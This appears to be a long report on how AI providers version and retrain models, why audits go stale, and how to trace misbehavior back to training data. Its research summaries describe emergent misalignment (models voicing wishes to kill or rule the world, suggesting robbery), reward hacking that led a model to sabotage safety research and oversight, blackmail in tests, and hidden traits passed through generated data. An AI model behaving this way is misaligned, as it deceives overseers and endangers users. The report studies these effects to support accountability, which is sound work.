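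The summary gives the least detail where an investigator would need it. OpenAI named types of site, such as research repositories and government resources, instead of listing web domains. Text, images, audio and video all fall into the highest size band. OpenAI says its answers about types and quantities of data apply to Astra and "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". Until OpenAI updates the summary, the same answers will describe the September model and any retrained version that follows it.

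### What providers promise about versions

A customer might not need the training history if the provider promised not to change the model. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) looked for such promises in the public documentation, policies and terms of six companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral, DeepSeek and Together AI, a platform that hosts DeepSeek's models. Facchini collected 43 passages as they stood on October 29, 2026, and sorted them by what they said about notice, model names, changes and contracts.

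No contract guaranteed that a particular model would stay stable or that the provider would announce changes to it, and every contract let the provider change or discontinue the service. OpenAI lets customers leave if it materially reduces functionality. Google may discontinue a programming interface at any time without liability. Mistral comes closest to a commitment by offering "reasonable" notice before it discontinues a service, but it does not specify how many days.

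The law adds few requirements. New York City requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools and lets employers rely on the result for up to a year. Facchini found no rule in the EU AI Act that sets a notice period when a supplier changes the general-purpose model inside someone else's high-risk system.

Providers make more specific promises in their documentation, which they can edit at any time. The table shows how much notice they say they will give before retiring a standard model, and what happened to the models in Facchini's study.

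| Company | Stated notice | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Google | None for stable models | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement among the models studied |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1, but no record of the notice given |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice period stated in their own policies. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. Two cases are too few to show a pattern, but they show that customers cannot rely on the published period when planning.

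Four of the six companies document aliases, and Mistral warns that people who use one may experience changes without notice. Four also offer pinned versions. Anthropic makes the firmest promise about these, but excludes its infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. On July 1, 2026, for example, it put Fable 5 back into service with the same weights but a new safety filter. OpenAI warns that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that the same model may then give different output.

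Even customers who specify a version number do not always get that version. Since October 8, 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this in a changelog, but software that requests 3.7 keeps working, and the responses do not show the switch.

Facchini coded the passages alone, with help from a language model, so there is no measure of whether another reader would have classified them the same way. The coding table is public, which makes mistakes easier to find. Large customers may have private contracts with better terms, which is the more important limit.

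### How an audit goes out of date

Outsiders can also look for changes by testing the models. The best-known early attempt is the 2023 study of ChatGPT by Chen, Zaharia and Zou. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that the study confused changed behavior with lost ability. In its first version, the arithmetic test used only prime numbers, so a model that switched from habitually answering "prime" to habitually answering "composite" would seem to have lost an ability it may never have had. In the programming test, the newer GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, which the study counted as a failure even when the code was correct.

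The researchers later added composite numbers, and GPT-4's fall from 84% to 51% comes from the revised study. The objection still matters for finding the cause. Formatting marks can break a customer's software just as bad code can, but they point to a change in how the model formats its output, which a developer can usually correct much more easily than a lost capability.

Facchini avoided this confusion by measuring a preference, which has no correct answer. Language models read a startup pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied, giving 216 profiles that each model judged 25 times. Facchini ran this audit on September 14, 2025, repeated it exactly a year later, and ran it again in October 2026 with five additional pitches. The three rounds took 248,400 requests in total.

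Every model favored founders from elite universities in all 16 runs on the original pitch. The preference was large and widespread enough to follow over time, and Facchini does not argue that it is unfair.

The preference outlasted most of the audited models. Of the four in the 2025 audit, Google and Mistral had shut down theirs within a year, and Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek's from the service that Facchini had used. Only GPT-4.1 remained, as a pinned version. When Facchini sent it identical prompts, the average advantage for elite founders had fallen from about €17,000 to €13,000, and an advantage for founders with French names over those with white American names had disappeared.

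Facchini measured nine such differences between groups of founders, and together they had changed by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.005). But with only 36 names in the study, no single change remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When Facchini repeated the audit five weeks later, the elite advantage was almost the same, which suggests that ordinary variation between runs doesn't account for the whole shift.

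The cause is unknown. OpenAI may have altered how it serves the model, which Facchini calls version drift, or replaced the model behind the name, which Facchini calls product drift. The output alone does not show which happened. Facchini's own records from 2025 are also incomplete because the software did not save the name of the model that answered each request.

Moving to a successor model creates a bigger problem for the customer, because an old audit can mislead people about where to look for bias as well as how large it is. DeepSeek's older model gave funded founders from elite universities about €30,000 more than other funded founders. With its successor, the gap was only about €9,000, so an auditor who checked the amounts would have reported that the bias had shrunk by more than two-thirds. But the gap in funding rates, also in favor of elite founders, grew from 7 to 33 percentage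 points.

Facchini tested the two DeepSeek models a year apart, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the new model from other changes during that time. Only OpenAI's old and new models were tested on the same day. Their overall patterns clearly differed, but the difference in the elite advantage was not statistically significant after correction.

Claude Fable 5.1's results raise the most doubt about whether version labels will solve the problem. Its preference for elite founders grew noticeably between September and October 2026, although every response carried the same model name. The cause could be a serving change that the label did not reflect, but the shift could also be noise, since Facchini repeated each model's run only once and cannot say how much Fable 5.1 normally varies.

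The study covers one artificial task, and Facchini developed its theory after seeing the results of the first two rounds. Served models do not always shift this much. Facchini cites a 2025 study by Chen, Kirshner and colleagues, which found that an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 showed largely the same biases in 18 tests of managerial decisions. But a customer can only find out whether a model has shifted by testing it again. Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever the provider announces a change, and keeping the exact prompts and scoring rules so that a change in the test is not mistaken for a change in the model.

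### Records that companies keep private

These surveys draw only on public documents, answers that companies agreed to publish, and the models' own output. A low score may mean that a company keeps poor records, or that it keeps good ones and does not share them.

Companies appear to hold much more information than they publish. When the transparency index first asked them to submit reports, in 2024, they released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025, Wan and colleagues found that for 59% of the indicators on data, computing power and other inputs, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point. Companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive in general, so the request probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

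Accounts of particular incidents also suggest that developers keep internal version records. Anthropic gave the exact dates of three changes to Claude Code, which would be hard without a reliable internal history. OpenAI describes encrypting Astra's checkpoints, restricting access to them and requiring an alignment evaluation before internal use, so it evidently saves checkpoints and has test results from before release. Only OpenAI's staff, or an auditor with access to its files, could establish whether it also keeps the reward settings and data for each version, and for how long.

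## Experiments on how retraining changes behavior

An investigator with access to a developer's files still has to know what to ask for. Experiments offer some guidance, because researchers can train copies of a model that differ in one respect and compare how they behave. If a detail changes the finished model's behavior, an investigator cannot explain the change from a record that omits it. The laws and forms for general-purpose models barely mention several of the details that matter most in these experiments.

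### Insecure code and broad misbehavior

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts on aims its developers and users would reject, and this misalignment was "emergent" because the training data contained no examples of those aims.

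How often the model gave misaligned answers depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was about 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had picked afterward for showing interesting behavior. On 48 questions fixed in advance, it was 6%.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code. They then generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on incorrect answers in any of these fields, but not after fine-tuning on correct ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, one copy fine-tuned only on incorrect car maintenance answers suggested a bank robbery.

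The same team got a similar result from reinforcement learning, in which the model has no wrong answers to copy. When they rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, for inaccurate responses, it became more misaligned as training went on. They suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during pretraining, including villains, and that rewarding bad answers makes it more likely to imitate the villains.

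Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest replication. They trained GPT-4o and 12 models with downloadable weights on 5,400 coding examples, once with insecure answers and once with secure ones, to control for the effect of fine-tuning on any code. Each model then completed 240 sentences, such as one about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. The DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote that it would confront the person with a gun.

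GPT-4o became misaligned again, and its results on a test of deception worsened by 23.1 percentage points. Of the other 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both training runs, and three more did in only one. Larger models tended to show a stronger effect, but with 13 models in all, the correlation depends heavily on a few very large ones.

### The same code with a stated purpose

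One of Betley's controls kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user gave an educational reason for wanting insecure code. Writing it therefore no longer deceived anyone. According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), this change prevented broad misalignment, although the models still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original requests.

Most descriptions of training data would leave out this difference. "Six thousand Python tasks with insecure answers" describes both data sets, and a program that scans the answers for security flaws would give the same result for each. A developer could also publish the same California summary for both, listing the same number of data points and the same sources. To explain why one model turned malicious and the other did not, an investigator needs the complete examples as the model received them, including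 the user's words and any system prompt.

The stated purpose does not protect a model completely. In *Inoculation Prompting*, misaligned answers returned a small fraction of the time when the system prompt mentioned an educational setting like the one in the training data. Misalignment can also reappear in response to certain cues when bad data is diluted. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were trained on sets of recipes. Between 10% and 30% of each set were deliberately harmful recipes for one type of dish, and the rest were harmless. The models showed misalignment at noticeable rates when a prompt touched on the subject of the harmful recipes. A company that tests a retrained model only with ordinary questions could therefore miss the misalignment and release the model. The training examples would help an investigator choose which cues to test.

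Other researchers have found less clear-cut results with this control than Betley's team did. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes one study in which models trained with the educational requests were significantly more misaligned than the original model, though less than those trained without them. In the paper's own experiments, neither kind of training consistently produced more misalignment than the other. The purpose of the data seems to matter a great deal in some models and much less in others.

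Format also affects misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), rewriting advice questions as coding tasks, or the reverse, sharply lowered misalignment even though the content stayed the same. Wang and colleagues varied the proportion of bad data by mixing correct and incorrect answers, and saw misalignment begin when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad.

Two models with the same base and the same training data can behave very differently because one trained for longer. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure coding skill by step 8 of 40 and was not yet measurably misaligned, but it became so as training continued. Schreiber and Goldstein found that in five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill. This didn't work for reckless medical advice. All 12 models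 they trained on it became misaligned, and early enough that stopping in time meant losing much of the skill. A record should include the number of steps and the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights). Checkpoints saved during the run would let an investigator find when the behavior began.

### Traits passed through unrelated data

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that training on such text can give a model a trait that no reader would find in the text. They called this effect subliminal learning.

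*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the method. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They keep only answers made up of numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a "student" on 10,000 of these lists, without the instruction about cats, and ask it to name its favorite animal. The student names cats more often than it did before, even though the fine-tuning data never mentioned them.

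Cloud's team also offered a mathematical reason, which depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Suppose that giving the teacher its trait moved its weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight, so that the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. A training step that reduces this difference (measured as squared error) moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, multiply the two movements together:

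Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

The right-hand side is a square times a positive number, so it cannot be negative. The student therefore moves at least partly toward the teacher, or not at all, whatever the training text is about. A student that starts from different weights has a different J, and imitating the teacher's outputs need not move it along Δ.

Most experiments have found that a shared base model affects whether one model's preference transfers to another trained on its output. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model with a preference for cats generated a million number sequences. After training on these sequences, a student model built on the same Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A student built on Llama, another company's model, did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*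 (2026) tested preferences for three animals in both directions between Qwen and another model family, OLMo, and found no transfer.

The trait can also be a skill. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher that had learned to count letters and then answered 11,000 general instructions. A student with the same base model trained on those answers and became 16.8 percentage points more accurate at counting letters. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control whose training answers came from a teacher without the skill.

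However, this transfer does not strictly require a shared base. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared thousands of small students with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased model. When teacher and student had the same base, 97% of students picked up more of the preference than any control did, and the typical gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had read their pretraining data in a different order, 19% of students beat every control, with a typical gain of only 0.8 points. Cloud's original experiments had found almost no transfer between models with different bases, perhaps because such a small effect is easy to miss.

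A developer also cannot rely on inspecting the data. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that kept the frequency with which the teacher had used each number. In one family of models, these random sequences still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference. The signal was largely the teacher's slight tendency to pick some numbers more often than others, which nobody would recognize as a preference for an animal.

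For generated training data, a developer can record the exact checkpoint that wrote it, the instructions that checkpoint received, and whether it shares a base with the model in training. OpenAI's public summary for GPT-6 Astra lists earlier models that wrote some of its training data, but not the checkpoints or their instructions. In Nief's experiment, the teacher differed from an ordinary model only in its instructions, so recording the model's name would not have revealed the difference.

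The links also need to run forward, from each generating model to every data set it produced and every model trained on that data. A developer who discovers in October that a March checkpoint had a fault could then list the models that may have inherited it. The list should include models from other families, though lower down, because *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work in which ordinary prose, unlike numbers, readily carried a trait between families.

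### Cheating in training that spread

In reinforcement learning, a model sometimes earns a high reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to repair a program might make the testing software exit before it runs any tests. On November 21, 2025, Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when training rewards this kind of cheating. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the researchers used real coding environments (sets of tasks with automatic scoring) from the development of Claude and gave the model information about ways to cheat.

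When the model learned to cheat during training, its scores on every test of misalignment worsened sharply. CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad* lists cooperating with hackers, framing colleagues and sabotaging safety research among the new behaviors. The researchers had not trained the model to do any of these things, or to undermine their efforts to stop reward hacking, which it tried to do when they had it work as a coding agent.

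Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the wider misbehavior, although the model still cheated. This resembles the result with insecure code, where a stated purpose changed what the model learned from the same answers.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both findings outside Anthropic. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would usually fail. The model's instructions described ways to cheat. They ran the training five times in each condition and measured misalignment with ten scores, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop a company from installing a monitoring system. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, but models whose instructions called cheating acceptable scored about the same as models trained on repaired versions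 of the problems, where cheating was impossible.

Their main experiment tested whether earlier training could provide the same protection. Before the reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Testing the model between the two stages would have suggested that the documents had worked. An investigator with records of only the last stage could not explain why this model came out worse.

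Other attempts have produced weaker effects. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute trained four models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families. With hints in the prompt, all four learned to cheat under most settings, but even the runs with the worst behavior had average misalignment rates of only 4% to 6%. Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking on real coding tasks made a model more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a milder effect, in which training a model to cheat on code raised its rate of flattering users from 36.2% to 58.7%.

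The most extreme misbehavior in the UK institute's experiment occurred when a configuration mistake combined two versions of it, so that models already trained on documents about cheating also received hints in their prompts. Golechha and colleagues could report this because they could still tell which settings each run had used. If a developer had recorded only the intended settings, its documentation would not have matched the experiment it ran.

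Rewards also change during training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes to 114 repositories of training environments during a single reinforcement learning run. Some tasks had exposed their answers, for example by including the correct repair in a project's version history. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a more preventive approach, using a separate agent to search the environments for ways to cheat until it could no longer find any. In either case, a model may have spent the first weeks of a run earning rewards for behavior its developers later made impossible.

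The final reward code would not show this. An investigator would need every version of the code, the training steps each version was used for, and a log of the cheats staff discovered and how often the model was using them. The European requirement to state what a model is designed to optimize for does not cover these records, because a model learns from the reward it actually receives, which can differ from the one its developers intended.

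### Repeating the same training run

Even with a complete record, the result of training can vary. A number called the random seed determines chance elements such as the order in which the model sees its examples. In one of the UK institute's experiments, two training runs of the same model differed only in their seed, and the resulting models framed an innocent colleague in 65% and 39% of tests.

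Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, measured this kind of variation in ordinary fine-tuning. They define a model recipe as everything that determines a training run except chance: the base model, the data, the procedure, the software and a policy on what may vary at random. They fine-tuned each of nine models on four amounts of training data to detect when another AI system had made up an answer. They ran each of the 36 resulting recipes 59 times, with a new seed each time, for 2,124 runs in total. They counted a run as a failure if the finished detector scored below 70% on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

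A recipe's average score can hide failures. One recipe had a mean score of 88%, well above the threshold, but 12 of its 59 runs failed, several with scores close to guessing. Most of its runs scored about 97%, and almost none scored near 88%. Across the experiment, 27 recipes had a mean above the threshold, and 15 of those failed in more than 10% of their runs.

A failed run is easy to overlook because a broken detector may never raise an alarm, which looks the same as having nothing to report. Published documentation rarely helps. Choi and colleagues examined 300 fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found that 296 had a model card. None stated how often training failed, and only three gave results from more than one run. Two cards described the released model as the best of three but didn't describe the others. Many listed the random seed,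 but that doesn't help a customer who retrains the model on different data.

They propose a "recipe card" that states the passing score, the number of runs, how many failed (including any the developer discarded), and an upper bound on the failure rate. If a recipe fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

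*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs, none of which failed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

After 20 successes in a row, a developer still cannot rule out a failure rate of one in eight. The example card in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* gives an upper bound of 3.8% on the failure rate after 59 runs without a failure, at 90% confidence. The developer also has to set the passing score and the number of runs beforehand, or it could keep running the test until the count looked good.

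This would complement an FDA change plan. Passing the plan's tests shows that one version is acceptable, but not whether the developer had to discard four others to get it. Four failed versions would suggest that the next scheduled retraining will probably fail too.

For the small models in the experiment, 59 runs took between seven minutes and about two and a half hours. Pretraining a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is far too expensive to repeat, so the developer trains it once. One success only bounds the failure rate at 95%, which rules out almost nothing. If staff also repair the rewards during the run, there is no fixed procedure to repeat.

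Results from smaller models are a poor substitute. When Choi and colleagues applied a recipe that had never failed in 59 runs to a closely related task, it failed in 20 of 29. The failure rate depends on the whole recipe, so changing the base model or the data means measuring it again. A developer can still repeat a short fine-tune several times from one saved checkpoint, but that measures only the variation the last stage adds.

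Chance also complicates the search for a cause. Suppose a recipe produces a harmful model half the time. An investigator removes a suspicious data set, retrains once and gets a harmless model. That would happen half the time even if the data set had nothing to do with the harm. Five harmless models in a row would be much better evidence, since chance alone would produce them only about 3% of the time. But the investigator would have to pay for five training runs.

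### Whether the laboratory exaggerates

Retraining may have smaller effects on companies' products than these experiments suggest. Researchers often use entirely bad data, while a developer's data is mostly good. The researchers also train for longer than the task needs, tell models how to cheat, and choose tasks where cheating is easy. Surprising results are also easier to publish than failed attempts to reproduce them. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all the misalignment caused by insecure code with 120 examples of secure code, so the varied training commercial models receive might undo much of the damage before release.

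Subliminal learning seems especially fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, an inexpensive form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In one test, the share of answers that named wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but only with an add-on of the right size and the same system prompt as in training. Without a system prompt, the share was 12.9%, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. Tang and colleagues did produce the effect by training all the weights, but in a much smaller model. They also found that it appeared more reliably when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, a method developers commonly use to make smaller models from larger ones.

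For these reasons, the experiments are poor evidence of how often production retraining causes harm. They are more useful for deciding what to record, because a developer has to save the prompts, the source of generated data and the reward code before it knows whether they mattered. Saving them costs very little compared with training the model.

Some evidence also comes from models that nobody was trying to make misbehave. OpenAI's researchers found that an internal version of GPT-4o, trained to answer every request, sometimes suggested suicide to users who had not mentioned it. Wang and colleagues think this behavior was probably an unintended result of that training, and further fine-tuning on harmless text written by people made the behavior worse. OpenAI has also reported that during some of the reinforcement learning meant to improve their abilities, o3 and later models came to reason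 more about how their work would be graded or overseen. Both changes are less dramatic than a chatbot recommending bank robbery, but they arose in OpenAI's own work and affected behavior that the training was not meant to change.

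## Experiments on tracing behavior back to training

An investigator has to work backward from a harmful answer to whatever in training produced it, whereas an experiment on retraining starts with a known change and measures its effects. Researchers have tried several ways of tracing behavior back to training on models they trained themselves, so that they could check the results against a known cause. The less computationally demanding methods identify possible causes, but confirming one usually requires retraining.

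### Finding when the behavior appeared

An investigator who has checkpoints saved during a training run can give each one the same test questions. Suppose the developer saved 64 checkpoints and the last one misbehaves. If the behavior appeared once and then stayed, the investigator can test the middle checkpoint, keep halving the range that contains the change, and find the first bad checkpoint in six tests. This search takes little compute because it involves no training. It fails if the behavior came and went, or if the developer kept only the final weights.

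*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) compares four public checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The base model failed to recall information from its prompt in 194 of 400 tests. It failed in 58 after supervised fine-tuning, then in 49 and 48 after two later stages. Nearly all the improvement came during supervised fine-tuning, but the comparison can't separate the effects of the data, the objective and the extra training, because all three changed at that stage.

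The same study followed a related model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's recall fell from 59% to 51%, although the training did not target recall. Knowing when a behavior changed narrows the search for the cause to one stage of training, but that stage may still contain dozens of data sets and reward signals.

### Retraining without a suspect

The most direct way to test a suspected cause is an ablation, which means retraining without it. The investigator needs the checkpoint that training started from, the complete data, the reward code and the settings. They usually also have to repeat the run, because results vary by chance.

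When many changes could have caused a harmful behavior, an investigator can reduce the number of retrainings by repeatedly halving the list. Suppose a developer made 16 changes between a version that behaved well and one that did not. Testing each change separately would take 16 retrainings, but if a single change is responsible, halving takes four. The investigator applies half the changes to the old version, checks whether the harm appears, and continues with the half that contains the harmful change. The table shows this search when only change 11 is harmful, and when changes 3 and 11 are harmful only together.

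| Run | Change 11 is harmful by itself | Changes 3 and 11 are harmful only together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apply 1–8: no harm, so search 9–16 | Apply 1–8: no harm, so search 9–16 |
| 2 | Apply 9–12: harm, so search 9–12 | Apply 9–12: no harm, so search 13–16 |
| 3 | Apply 9–10: no harm, so search 11–12 | Apply 13–14: no harm, so search 15–16 |
| 4 | Apply 11: harm, so blame 11 | Apply 15: no harm, so blame 16 |

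In the right-hand column, the investigator blames change 16, which had nothing to do with the harm. The first run separated changes 3 and 11, so no later run could produce the behavior. A fifth run with change 16 alone would expose the mistake.

The investigator could then keep changes 9 to 16 in place and repeatedly halve changes 1 to 8, which would identify change 3 in three runs. Next, the investigator could keep change 3 in place and halve changes 9 to 16 in the same way, which would identify change 11 in three more. The whole search would take 11 runs, compared with 120 to try every pair. Doing each run five times to allow for chance would bring the total to 55.

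Removing changes one at a time from the harmful version would also find both responsible changes in 16 runs, because the harm occurs only when both are present. This method fails when either of two changes is enough to cause the harm by itself. Removing one leaves the other in place, so the harm continues and the test identifies neither as a cause.

It can also be hard to remove all the training data that contributes to a behavior. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small language models with and without certain kinds of sentences. When they removed sentences with words such as "anymore" that normally need a negative, their largest model's accuracy on that point of grammar fell from 86% to 54%, close to chance. Removing facts was less effective. For each fact that a model trained on Wikipedia had learned, they removed every sentence that mentioned both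 halves of it, such as a city and its country, and many that mentioned only one. The original model got about 660 of the tested facts right, and the retrained model still got about 400 of those right. It may have inferred them from related facts or picked the most likely answer. So if a behavior persists after a data set is removed, that data set may still have contributed to it, along with other material the investigator left in.

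### Influence functions

Retraining once for every training example would be impossible for a large model. Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate the effect of each example without any retraining. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the standard formula. For a training example *z* and a test example *t*, the influence is:

I(*z*, *t*) = −∇L(*t*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

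L is the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. The gradient ∇L lists how much the loss on one example would change if each weight went up slightly. The Hessian H is a table of how those gradients change as the weights move, averaged over the training data. The influence is minus the gradient of the test loss, times the inverse of the Hessian, times the gradient of the training example's loss. The last two terms estimate how far the weights would move if the training example counted for more in training, and the first converts that movement into a change in the test loss.

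As a simple example, a model with a single weight *w* predicts that every hospital stay will last *w* days, and its loss is half the squared error. The training data contains 100 stays that average 5 days, so training sets *w* to 5. One of those stays lasted 15 days. The test patient stayed 4 days, which gives a test loss of ½ × (5 − 4)² = 0.5.

For this loss, the gradient is the prediction minus the true value, which is 5 − 4 = 1 for the test patient and 5 − 15 = −10 for the 15-day patient. The Hessian is 1, so the influence is −(1 × 1 × −10) = 10. Because the influence is positive, giving the 15-day patient more weight would make the test prediction worse. Removing that patient takes away one hundredth of the total weight, so the predicted fall in test loss is 10/100 = 0.10. Retraining without the patient lowers *w* to 4.90 and the test loss to 0.404, a fall of 0.096, which is very close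 to the estimate.

The influence-function estimate gets less accurate when the example makes up more of the data. With only ten stays and the same average, the formula would predict that the test loss falls by 1.0, when it started at only 0.5. Influence functions are suited to small changes to the data, but an investigator often wants to know what would have happened without a whole data set.

The sign can also cause confusion. Sindlinger and colleagues leave out the minus because they measure the effect of removing an example rather than the effect of giving it more weight. Comparing scores from two programs without checking which convention each one uses may make the worst examples look like the most helpful ones.

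### Approximations for large models

For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian would have 49 billion billion entries, so nobody computes it. The crudest approximation, gradient similarity, ignores the Hessian and checks whether the training example and the test example would change the weights in similar directions. K-FAC and its refinement EK-FAC work one layer at a time and replace each layer's part of the Hessian with the product of two much smaller matrices. TrackStar and TRAK compress the gradients first. These methods need the trained weights and the exact training examples, and most need a full pass over the data to estimate the Hessian. TracIn also uses checkpoints saved during training.

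The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, where moving the weights in any direction increases the loss, but developers normally stop training before that point. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several earlier studies that found influence functions unstable and inaccurate on larger networks.

These methods therefore have to be judged mostly by experiment, and the results have conflicted. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and ignores the model completely. It beat influence functions on some benchmarks but not on *DATE-LM* (2025), which covers choosing training data, filtering out toxic examples and tracing facts.

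Sindlinger and colleagues used their controlled models to check whether the ten highest-scoring examples contained the relevant grammar or fact. Results depended heavily on the subject. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained the relevant grammar. For sentences such as "The boy hurt himself", the best method reached only 30%, while BM25 scored 100%, presumably because it could search for the word "himself". For facts, the best results were 35% with one text collection and 26% with Wikipedia. K-FAC was the most consistent of the three approximations tested. Repeating all the experiments would take about 730 hours of computing on a single graphics processor (GPU-hours), even though the models are far smaller than any commercial chatbot.

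Many of the apparent mistakes were reasonable. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" may well help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". For facts about a pair of names, 66% of the top examples from Wikipedia mentioned only one of the names. Some of these examples probably did contribute, since removing the sentences that mentioned both names often left the fact intact. An investigator should expect a list of relevant material, and the first item may not be the source.

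In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this uncertainty by teaching a model with 4 billion weights the outputs of made-up programming functions, so that only their own documents could have supplied the answers. TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10% when each fact appeared in 50 documents with different wording. EK-FAC's result fell from 70% to 45% with the same change. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test question reduced TRAK's result to almost zero. BM25 did well throughout, although it had unusual function names to search for.

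Repetition is normal in real training data, so this is a serious weakness. Yu and colleagues traced it to the usual score, which averages over every word in a document even though only a few words carried the fact. The usual loss makes this worse. If the model gives the correct next word a probability *p*, the gradient of the usual loss is (1 − *p*) times the gradient of an alternative called negative log-odds. For a word the model predicts with 99% confidence, the usual gradient is only a hundredth as large as the alternative's, so the words the model learned best contribute least to the score.

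Switching to the alternative loss and counting only the ten highest-scoring words improved results by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. The researchers then tested the alternative loss on an outside benchmark by deleting the top-ranked documents and retraining. The deletion cut the model's factual accuracy by 8% with TRAK's original ranking and by 40% with the alternative loss, so the alternative loss was much better at identifying documents that affected accuracy. The researchers still advise caution in using attribution for high-stakes purposes, including tracing emergent misalignment.

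### Which bad advice did the damage

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested influence scores on that problem. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Afterward, about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They then ranked the examples by influence, removed a fifth of them and fine-tuned again, repeating each experiment 12 times with different random seeds.

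| Examples removed | Misaligned answers afterward |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random fifth | About 45% |
| The most influential fifth | About 40% |
| The least influential fifth | Almost 55% |

The scores clearly contain information, because removing the same number of examples had opposite effects depending on which ones were removed. A separate program rated how harmful each example looked, but removing the fifth it rated most harmful made no significant difference. Reading through the data to find the most shocking advice would probably have been just as unhelpful.

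Removing the 1,180 worst examples left most of the misalignment in place, and training on a random 5% of the data produced about as much of it as training on the full set. In this case, more or less any few hundred examples could have caused it. It would be more useful for an investigator to know that the data set as a whole caused the misalignment and who added that data set, which a log of data sets can record without influence scores.

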